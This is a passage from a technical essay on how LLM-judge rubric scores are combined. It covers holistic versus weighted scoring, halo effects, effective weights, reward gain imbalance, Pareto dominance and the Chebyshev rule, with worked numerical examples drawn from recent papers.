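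One overall score was more accurate on three of the four tests. On the biology answers, whose rubrics had up to 22 items, the list of items helped the three weaker judges and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. The other two methods, which rewrite or tune the prompt automatically, often made the grades less accurate. On HarmBench, a rewritten rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436.

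The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with older or smaller judges, not with the other four methods. The table also does not isolate the effect of adding scores, because criteria decomposition changed the wording of the rubric and used weights that an optimiser set from only 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues think the optimiser overfitted to those examples. The human grades also favour a single overall judgement, because the experts who marked the essays gave each one a holistic grade. A judge that does the same imitates them more closely than one that adds up subscores.

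An evaluator could also show the judge the whole rubric but still ask for a verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared this with judging one criterion at a time. In September 2026 they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels.

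Reading the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Nearly all the gain for Luna and Gemini came from a set of essays by language learners, on which Luna had matched only 14% of the human labels and Gemini 30%. Without those essays, the differences were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all within the margin of error. Whole-rubric judging cost a little over half as much for Luna and Gemini.

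The two modes disagreed on 24% of Luna's individual verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's, whereas repeating the whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12%. Seeing the other criteria therefore influences a judge, but outside the learner essays it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. If one overall score beats a sum, it is probably because of how the judge combines the criteria, since reading them together doesn't make it much better at assessing each one.

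Combining the criteria differently may not improve accuracy much, however. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the aggregation, adding importance weights or combining the criteria in a hierarchy. Neither change improved accuracy consistently, and importance weights gained just 0.27 points with one of the judges. The paper tested only formulas, so its results don't rule out a larger gain from an overall judgement.

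### The judge's hidden trade-offs

The weights in a weighted sum show the trade-offs between criteria, but with implicit aggregation the judge makes those trade-offs without stating them, and they may have little to do with the rubric. The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that model judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and that they give criteria unequal importance without being told to.

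A rubric's author can try to steer the judge with labels such as "essential", but these brought no measurable improvement in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues described earlier. One possible reason is that the labels did not affect the judge's scores.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how far a judge's overall verdicts follow from its own criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. The judge compared each answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much weight each criterion should have, and then gave an overall verdict. It gave all six scores in a single reply, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

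Feuer and colleagues then looked for the formula that best predicted the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. They first fitted a weighted sum, then added the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The products let the effect of one score depend on another. The table shows how much of the variation in the overall verdicts each formula explained.

| Judge | Weighted sum | With squares and products | Unexplained |
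|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

The squares and products added only 2 to 4 points, which weakens the argument that an overall judgement captures subtle dependence between criteria. For example, if these judges had often withheld credit for style when an answer was wrong, the product of correctness and style should have improved the predictions noticeably.

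Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric. A low share of explained variation doesn't prove this, because a judge may reasonably weight the criteria differently for different questions. Suppose a judge considers only correctness on half of the questions and only style on the other half, and the two scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. Every verdict then follows exactly from the criterion scores, yet the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and explains only half of the variation.

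This defence is weaker when the scores are correlated. If correctness and style correlate at 0.9, the same judge would leave just 5% unexplained. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests a halo effect, where one general impression influences all the scores. Changes in the weights therefore probably explain only part of the gap, and the rest is a mix of random error and qualities missing from the rubric. The judges in this study are also old now, and the best of them left far less unexplained than the worst.

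When Feuer and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranking of models, a weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of it. They think the ranking method hid the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over hundreds of questions would also cancel much of the random error, so an overall judgement and a weighted sum can rank models almost identically while disagreeing about many single answers. Hidden trade-offs would then do more harm when picking the best answer to one question, or in training, than on a leaderboard.

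A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the unexplained part as a bias to be contained. Its method pulls a judge's scores towards the middle and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to move the published scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The adjustment makes the scores look less precise, but a reader still can't tell how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

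### Reporting the scores separately

If the trade-offs between criteria are contestable under a formula and invisible under an overall judgement, an evaluator might decline to make them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) objects that a single number doesn't show why an answer received it or help anyone find the fault in the answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric paper, the judge had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity on synthetic chatbot conversations. It missed most of the long-winded replies, and an overall score would have hidden this failure. They also fed the pass rate on each criterion back to an AI agent that writes peer reviews, which raised its score from 0.47 to 0.85.

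Separate scores still allow some comparisons. One answer dominates another if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. Discarding every dominated answer leaves the Pareto-optimal ones, and the user can choose among them.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

On accuracy and completeness alone, B dominates C, and A, B and C all dominate D. A is more accurate than B and C but less complete, so it can't be ranked against either. The result is a partial order, with four of the six pairs ranked and two unranked. The user still has to choose between A and B, since neither is dominated.

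Anyone who wants more of each quality can accept the dominance order, whatever weights they prefer. If one answer dominates another, every set of positive weights ranks it higher. If it doesn't, either the two answers score the same on every criterion or the other answer is better on at least one. In the second case, a large enough weight on that criterion ranks the other answer higher. The dominance order therefore keeps exactly the rankings on which all positive weights agree.

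When clarity is added as a criterion, C is no longer dominated, because it is clearer than B. Now no answer dominates A, B or C, and only the three pairs that include D are settled. Adding criteria tends to leave more answers undominated, because each new criterion gives an answer another chance to be better at something. An undominated answer can become dominated only if it had tied with another answer on every earlier criterion.

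Simple probability shows how fast the set grows. Suppose that scores on different criteria are independent and never tie. One answer then beats another on all K criteria with probability 1/2ᴷ, so dominance settles a pair with probability 2/2ᴷ. That is a half for two criteria and a quarter for three. The expected number of undominated answers among n, written M(n, K), follows from

M(n, K) = M(1, K − 1)/1 + M(2, K − 1)/2 + … + M(n, K − 1)/n

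with M(n, 1) = 1. To see why, line up the answers from best to worst on the last criterion. Only the answers ahead of the i-th one can dominate it, and they do so only if one of them also beats it on the other K − 1 criteria. The i-th answer escapes this with probability M(i, K − 1)/i. For 16 answers, the size of the groups in the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the formula gives:

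| Criteria | Undominated answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 11.9 |
| 11 | 15.9 |

With 11 criteria, the median for HealthBench, dominance eliminates almost no answers. If the criteria are independent and scores never tie, it settles about 0.1% of pairs. It settles more in real rubrics, because good answers tend to score well on many criteria at once and yes/no items produce ties. If an answer satisfies each of 11 independent yes/no items half the time, dominance settles about 8% of pairs, which still leaves most undecided.

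An answer can also avoid elimination for a poor reason. Dominance eliminates none of the four answers used earlier to compare combination rules, not even T, which is complete and clear but entirely wrong. A lead of 0.01 on clarity is enough to keep an answer that is far worse on every other criterion, and an error by the judge can produce that lead. Evaluators could ignore differences below some threshold, or set a minimum for accuracy before looking for dominated answers, but both steps bring back judgements about how much each criterion matters.

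### Who makes the trade-off

Defenders of a total score argue that the developer has to choose, because a chatbot shows its user only one reply even when three candidates remain. Picking at random treats the three as equally good, which is itself a view about how the criteria trade off. The user could choose only by reading all three, and a patient asking about insulin is poorly placed to weigh accuracy against clarity.

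People comparing models have less need for a single total. A hospital choosing a chatbot makes the decision once, has time to study a table of scores, and may care about different qualities from another hospital. Separate scores suit this case well, and they can be published alongside a total, as HealthBench does with its overall score and its scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. But ranking models from first to last on a leaderboard requires deciding how much each quality counts, and a reader who sees only the separate scores must decide this before buying anything.

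A partial order is hardest to use in training, because the reinforcement learning that Gunjal and colleagues use requires a number for every answer. A developer could reward each answer by the number of other answers it dominates, but with 11 criteria most answers would get zero and the model would have little to learn from. That count is also a scalarisation, and its trade-offs are harder to work out than those of a weighted sum.

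## Does a weight have the influence it states?

The weights in a weighted sum show how it trades one criterion against another, but a criterion's influence on which answers rank highest also depends on how widely its scores vary and whether they vary with the scores on other criteria. Accuracy and clarity may therefore have unequal influence even if an evaluator gives each a weight of 0.5.

### Spread

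Suppose that accuracy and clarity each have a weight of 0.5, that their scores are uncorrelated, and that the standard deviations are 0.20 for accuracy and 0.05 for clarity. A weight of 0.5 divides a score's variance by four, so accuracy contributes 0.25 × 0.20² = 0.01 to the variance of the total, and clarity contributes 0.25 × 0.05² = 0.000625. Accuracy's share is 94% and clarity's is 6%. If the scores are normally distributed, the total ranks 92% of pairs of answers in the same order as accuracy alone would, but only 58% in the same order as clarity alone would. Random ordering would match 50%.

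The average score on a criterion has no such effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had model judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and found that changing the rating scale could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 7. Such a shift could move many answers across a pass mark, but if it is the same for every answer, it does not change their ranking.

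Yes/no items differ in spread too. If a share p of the answers satisfies an item, the item's variance is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an item that half of the answers satisfy and 0.0475 for one that 95% do. With equal weights, the first item contributes about five times as much variance to the score as the second, and an item that every answer satisfies contributes none.

When criteria are correlated, the share of criterion i is

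eᵢ = wᵢ × (w₁cov(sᵢ, s₁) + … + wₙcov(sᵢ, sₙ)) / var(S)

where cov(sᵢ, sᵢ) is the variance of sᵢ. The shares sum to 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace this measure to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight in 1968.

Correlations between criteria can greatly change their shares. Suppose that three criteria have the same spread and the same weight, and that accuracy correlates at −0.5 with both completeness and clarity, perhaps because longer and more polished answers contain more mistakes. If completeness and clarity are uncorrelated with each other, the total is uncorrelated with accuracy, so accuracy's share is zero even though it has a third of the weight. Raising its weight to 0.5 and lowering the others to 0.25 gives accuracy a share of 100%, because the total is then uncorrelated with both completeness and clarity.

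The formula still works correctly, because the weights set the exchange rate between the criteria whatever the spreads are. If the answers are about equally clear, clarity shouldn't decide which one wins. But the scores are misleading if the answers differ in clarity and the judge gives nearly all of them the same clarity score. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a model judge gave most of the models it compared nearly identical safety scores, so safety would hardly have affected the ranking in a weighted sum at any ordinary weight. To tell whether the models were equally safe or the judge was insensitive, an evaluator would need human scores for some of the same answers.

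### Standardising the scores

The usual remedy for unequal spread is to standardise each criterion before weighting it, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every criterion then has a standard deviation of 1. In the first example, standardising gives the same ranking as weighting the raw scores at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for clarity.

Standardising also stops a reward from dominating the sum just because its scale is large. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, in which the variance of one large-scale reward makes up 91% of the sum of all the variances and covariances, although that reward correlates only weakly with the other two. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives all three the same variance.

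However, the mean and standard deviation depend on which answers the evaluator compares, so the total does too. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights on the raw scores, the second scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.70. The table shows what happens when the evaluator adds a third answer and standardises the scores.

| Third answer (accuracy, clarity) | First answer's total | Second answer's total | Higher of the two |
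|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate but fairly clear (0.1, 0.65) | −0.12 | 0.81 | Second |
| Accurate but unreadable (0.8, 0) | 0.71 | −0.06 | First |

An unreadable third answer widens the spread of the clarity scores, so the difference in clarity between the first two counts for less. An inaccurate third answer likewise reduces how much their difference in accuracy counts.

Some methods for training models standardise within very small sets. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward over the answers to a single question before adding the rewards. If four of eight answers satisfy a yes/no item, they score 2 standard deviations higher on it than the answers that don't. If seven of the eight satisfy it, the gap is 3 standard deviations, so the same item counts 1.5 times as much on a question where failures are rare.

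An evaluator can avoid this by estimating the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of past answers. Totals then stay comparable, but the criteria will have equal spread in a new set of answers only if that set resembles the old one. Paruolo and colleagues add that standardising may work poorly when scores are very skewed, as they are for an item that nearly every answer satisfies. Standardising also leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged.

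### Reward gain imbalance

The spread of a criterion's scores reflects both real differences between answers and the way the judge scores them. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues separated the two using answers with true labels for whether they satisfy each criterion. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it minus the average for answers that don't. If the judge is confident about word count but uncertain about tone, word count will have the larger gain, and satisfying it will add more to the total.

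If criterion k has weight wₖ and gain Δₖ, satisfying it raises the expected total by wₖΔₖ. Fan and colleagues call differences between the gains "reward gain imbalance". When their main judge, Mistral-7B, gave continuous log-probability scores on the public dataset PointRubric, the average gain was 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Converting the scores to yes or no didn't make the gains equal, because the judge made more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

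To see how this affects rankings, take two answers i and j, where i satisfies more of the K criteria. With equal weights, the difference between their totals splits exactly into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

- B, the base signal, is the average gain times the number of extra criteria that i satisfies, divided by K. It favours the better answer as long as the average gain is positive.
- G, the imbalance, compares the gains of the criteria that only i satisfies with those of the criteria that only j satisfies, after subtracting the average gain from each, and divides by K.
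- E, the residual, is what remains. It comes from scores that are higher or lower than the judge's average for answers with the same true label.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 2 and 3, which average 5, and there are no residuals. Answer i satisfies the second and third criteria, and j satisfies only the first. The base signal is 5 × 1/3, or 1.67. The imbalance is (−3 − 2 − 5)/3, or −3.33, so i's score minus j's is −1.67, and j scores higher despite being the worse answer. If i instead satisfies the first two criteria and j only the third, the imbalance is +1.33 and i scores higher by 3.

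The data show the same pattern. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% when G favoured the worse one. The gap was smaller with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B (98.08% and 94.25%). On a harder dataset, RubricHub-6, the figures were 97.24% and 75.71% for Mistral, and 98.26% and 89.90% for Qwen.

Making the gains equal, the obvious solution, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion so that answers satisfying it averaged 1 and the others averaged 0, which removes G entirely. On PointRubric, the share of answer groups that Mistral's scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

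Rescaling scores to equalise the gains also divides the residuals by the gain. If the judge's scores typically stray by 1 point on every criterion, that error becomes 0.1 on a criterion with a gain of 10 and 0.5 on one with a gain of 2. Equalising the gains therefore gives the most influence to errors on the criteria where the judge is worst at telling success from failure. Unequal gains can act as rough confidence weights, because those criteria then move the total less. Standardising can do similar harm when a criterion's scores have a small spread because the judge can't assess it well.

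Importance weights that are correct for the true labels don't reliably improve rankings based on a judge's scores either. In another test, PointRubric's official weights, 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones, defined the true ranking. For each of two judges and five ways of transforming the scores, Fan and colleagues combined the judge's scores with the official weights and with equal weights. The official weights ranked more groups correctly than equal weights in four of the ten cases, fewer in four, and the same number in two. Weights that a small neural network learned from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten cases, but evaluators usually lack such labels.

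### Dual-center clipping

Fan and colleagues leave the gains unequal but limit how much any one score can affect the result. Their method, dual-center clipping, needs no labels. It pools the judge's scores for all the answers to a question on all the criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then raises every score below the lower median to that median, lowers every score above the upper median to that median, and averages the results.

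In the example where the worse answer won, suppose i scores 0, 2 and 3, and j scores 10, 0 and 0. If the other answers in the group make the two medians 0 and 3, j's score of 10 falls to 3 and its average falls from 3.33 to 1. The average for i stays at 1.67, so i now wins. Scores between the medians keep their exact values, which avoids most of the ties that yes/no scores create.

The table gives the percentage of groups that each method ranked entirely correctly.

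| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equalised gains | Dual-center clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Clipping beat the raw scores in all four rows, but most of the gains are small. Out of 417 groups in this part of PointRubric, clipping gained eight for Mistral and two for Qwen. Only the last row shows a substantial gain, 29 groups out of 565, and the labels for RubricHub-6 come from a model's review, not from people. In the test that used official weights as the standard, clipping did slightly worse than raw scores when Qwen's scores were weighted equally (81.00% against 81.57%).

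Most of the benefit of clipping comes from limiting high scores. Across all the groups, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 correctly, and clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004. Changing the judge mattered more than changing the rule, since replacing Mistral with Qwen raised the result for raw scores on RubricHub-6 from 14.87% to 36.99%.

The differences were larger in a training experiment. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen as the judge, and tested it on WritingBench. Before training, the model scored 43.3 out of 100. After training, its average over three runs was 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with scores converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with dual-center clipping.

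### Counting the same thing twice

Repeating a quality in a rubric raises its weight, and raises its influence even more. Suppose two of three equally weighted yes/no items are the same item in different words, and the third is independent and just as variable. The repeated item has two-thirds of the points but accounts for 80% of the variance in the total, because doubling a weight quadruples its contribution to the variance.

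Some guidance for rubric writers is meant to prevent this double counting. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) includes an instruction not to penalize the same error several times. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests imagining the rubric without one of its items. The item is redundant if removing it would change only how the points are divided and not what the rubric assesses. Related items can still be worth keeping. For example, an answer must be valid JSON (a common data format) to have the required keys, but it can be valid JSON without having them.

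Even when items pass this test, an answer can lose points on several of them for a single fault. In the bicarbonate rubric, applying the right formula, showing the steps and using the patient's values accurately are separate skills. But an answer that gives the safe dose without any calculation would probably fail all three and lose 11 of the 22 points for one omission. *Chasing the Tail* also tells writers to split compound items into single facts, which makes each item easier to judge but creates more items that an answer can fail for the same reason.

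Correlated criteria gain influence even when they measure different things. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, standardises the scores and averages them, so that each criterion has a stated weight of one third. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the effective weights are 39% each for teaching and administration and 23% for publications.

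In published rankings, too, an indicator's influence can differ from its weight. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, weighted its four indicators at between 11% and 33%. Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had roughly equal influence, because they correlated at 0.70 or more. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence.

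The weights can be calculated from the influence each criterion should have. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) multiplies the stated weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, which makes each criterion's correlation with the total proportional to its stated weight. For the dean, this gives weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others, and all three then correlate at 0.68 with the total. But some of the calculated weights may be negative. When Paruolo and colleagues did a similar calculation for five indices, four needed at least one negative weight, so no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the developers of those four had stated.

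A negative weight rewards an answer for doing worse on something the evaluator wants. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, observed this with whitening, the correlation-based method that Shen and colleagues used for rubrics. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, whitening turns the smaller weight negative once their correlation exceeds

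2ab / (a² + b²)

Decorrelating two rewards before adding them can make one of the weights negative. With a weight of 1 for correct mathematics and 0.3 for correct formatting, the formatting weight becomes negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In one experiment the correlation was about 0.98, which changed the weights on the standardised scores to 2.94 for mathematics and −2.01 for formatting. The average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

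Correlation alone doesn't show that a correction is needed. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights express how much each raw reward matters, the ordinary sum is already right. When good answers tend to be both complete and clear, an answer with both qualities deserves credit for both. When two items repeat each other, deleting one is safer than reweighting them, because reweighting can produce a negative weight.

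### Halo

Scores on different criteria can also correlate because of the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920, and model judges can show it too. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that these judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

Halo weakens the influence of every weight. Suppose that each score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance: the answer's true quality on that criterion, and the judge's general impression, which is the same for every criterion. Suppose also that the true qualities are uncorrelated. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for completeness and clarity, the impression accounts for 69% of the variance in the total and true accuracy for 25%. True accuracy would account for only 50% even if accuracy had all the weight.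 Halo also makes different sets of weights produce similar totals, so a finding that the weights hardly matter may mean only that the judge scored the same impression several times.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in essay scoring. Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so a plain correlation between the scores would exaggerate halo. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that allowed for the quality of each essay, the harshness of each judge and the difficulty of each competency, then correlated the parts of the scores that these factors did not explain. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

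These judges had scored all five competencies in a single reply. A common recommendation for avoiding halo is to judge each criterion separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch did in their main runs. Sunkavalli tested this by asking six of the cheaper judges to score 125 of the essays again, with a separate request for each competency. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease. The test was exploratory and was added after the planned study. It measured halo, not accuracy, and scores that are more independent of each other aren't necessarily more correct.

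Whether model judges show more halo than people is still an open question. In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, halo averaged 0.26 for judges scoring the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained human raters scoring two sets of English essays, but the criteria differed as well as the essays. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the judges showed less halo.

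| Essay set | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the measure is unstable. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. Sunkavalli therefore doesn't conclude that models are better than people.

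## Can a weighted sum pick the balanced answer when criteria conflict?

Even if every criterion has the influence the evaluator intends, a weighted sum can fail to rank a good answer first, whatever the weights. Suppose an evaluator scores three answers to the same question on accuracy and clarity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Total, weights 0.3, 0.7 | Total, weights 0.5, 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7, 0.3 |
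|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A is accurate but hard to follow, C is easy to follow but mostly wrong, and B is passable on both counts. B is Pareto-optimal, because neither A nor C is at least as good on both criteria, but it never has the highest weighted sum. The scores of A and C add up to 1.2 on each criterion, so their weighted sums also add up to 1.2 for any weights that sum to 1. At least one of them therefore reaches 0.6, while B always gets 0.55. B beats A only if the weight on accuracy is below 0.42, and beats C only if it is above 0.58.

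### The outer boundary

On a graph with accuracy on the horizontal axis and clarity on the vertical axis, answers with the same total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the weights. To find the highest total, the evaluator slides this line up and to the right until it touches only the last answer. B lies below the line from A to C, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C, and B never has the highest total. Only answers on the outer convex boundary, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points, can have the highest total.

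A Pareto front is convex if it has no dents, like the quarter-circle that McClelland used to test equal weights. A weighted sum can reach every part of a convex front. A front with a dent is non-convex (some papers say "concave"), and no weights select the answers inside the dent. Small changes in the scores can move an answer into or out of a dent. If B scored 0.65 on both criteria, a weighted sum would select it at any accuracy weight between 0.42 and 0.58.

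With positive weights, an answer always scores higher than any answer it dominates, because no term in its total is smaller and at least one is larger. Any answer with the highest total is therefore Pareto-optimal. But if clarity had a weight of zero, A would tie with an answer that scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, even though A is better.

The converse is false, because B is Pareto-optimal but doesn't win under any positive weights. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, trace the first result to work by Geoffrion in 1968 and note that varying the weights might not recover the whole Pareto front unless the problem is convex.

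Dents are common when an evaluator chooses among a few answers. Suppose that three answers have random scores on two criteria, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that none of the three dominates another. Reversing both scales, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, leaves all three undominated but moves the middle answer to the opposite side of the line between the other two. Both sides are therefore equally likely, and half the time no weights select the middle answer. When a very large number of answers have random scores like these, a theorem that Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke proved in 1963 implies that about a third of the Pareto-optimal answers cannot be selected with any weights. The dents are then shallow, so the evaluator loses little by missing the answers in them.

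### Evenly spaced weights

An evaluator who is unsure of the weights might try several and compare the results. Das and Dennis (1997) showed in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that this can be misleading even when the Pareto front is convex, because evenly spaced weights don't necessarily produce evenly spaced trade-offs.

They explain that the weights determine the slope of the front at the selected point, not how far along the front it lies. Suppose the best clarity available at accuracy x is 1 − x². A small gain in accuracy from x then reduces clarity by 2x times that gain. If accuracy has a weight of w and clarity has a weight of 1 − w, the sum selects the point where 2x equals w/(1 − w). If w is above two-thirds, it selects the high-accuracy end of the front. The left half of the table shows the result for five evenly spaced weights.

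| Even weight on accuracy | Accuracy, clarity | Corrected weight on accuracy | Accuracy, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.17, 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60, 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 1, 0 | 0.65 | 0.92, 0.15 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |

With even weights, the last two points coincide, and no point has an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that no compromise exists in that range.

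*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) corrects the weights by measuring the front. It solves the problem for a set of evenly spaced weights, adds up the distances between neighbouring results, and estimates the fraction of the front's length covered up to each weight. It then chooses new weights that should divide that length equally, and repeats. The right half of the table shows one round of a simplified version that joins the measured distances with straight lines. The full method fits a smooth curve and blends each new estimate with the last.

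In a simple game that trades treasure against travel time, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 1.5 times with SURF. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for summary quality and factual faithfulness. SURF cut the average ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9. This ratio varied widely between batches of 64 posts, but a steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, also fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

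Better spacing doesn't help with B. However finely an evaluator divides the weights, a sum goes straight from C to A.

### The weighted Chebyshev rule

Selecting B requires a different rule or different scores. The weighted Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal, zᵢ, usually the best score available on each criterion. It measures how far an answer falls short of each ideal, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest result:

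T = the largest of λ₁(z₁ − s₁), λ₂(z₂ − s₂), …, λₙ(zₙ − sₙ)

The answer with the smallest T wins. In the example, the ideal is 0.9 on both criteria.

| Answer | Accuracy shortfall | Clarity shortfall | T, weights 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.300 |

B wins for any accuracy weight between 0.37 and 0.63. On the graph, answers with the same T lie on a right-angled corner, which fits into dents that the weighted sum's straight line can't reach.

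The evaluator can select any Pareto-optimal answer X by making each criterion's weight proportional to one divided by X's shortfall on that criterion. All of X's weighted shortfalls are then equal. An answer with a smaller T would have to fall short by less than X on every criterion, so it would dominate X, which is impossible because X is Pareto-optimal. If any of X's shortfalls is zero, the evaluator first raises the ideal by a small margin to avoid dividing by zero. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, include such a margin in their definition and prove that the rule covers the whole Pareto front.

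Unlike a sum with positive weights, the rule can give two answers the same score when one is better. With equal weights, an answer scoring 0.55 for accuracy and 0.7 for clarity has the same T as B, 0.175, even though it is better than B, because only the largest shortfall counts. An evaluator can break such ties with a plain sum.

A learning program may not find every solution that a scoring rule can reach in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule in a small environment with a non-convex front. Programs trained with the weighted sum found only the extreme solutions. Those trained with the Chebyshev rule also found several others but still missed part of the front. A method that keeps track of the whole set of undominated options found most of the front.

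Those who prefer a sum can transform the scores before adding them. The square root is not curved enough to select B here, since A's square roots average 0.748 and B's average 0.742. Adding logarithms does select B, because it ranks answers by the product of their scores, which is 0.30 for B and 0.27 for A and C.

### Mixing lopsided answers

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that a chatbot can vary its answers. A model that writes A half the time and C the other half averages 0.6 on both criteria, which is better than B on both. A model that always writes B is therefore not Pareto-optimal in average scores, so the weighted sum correctly ranks it lower.

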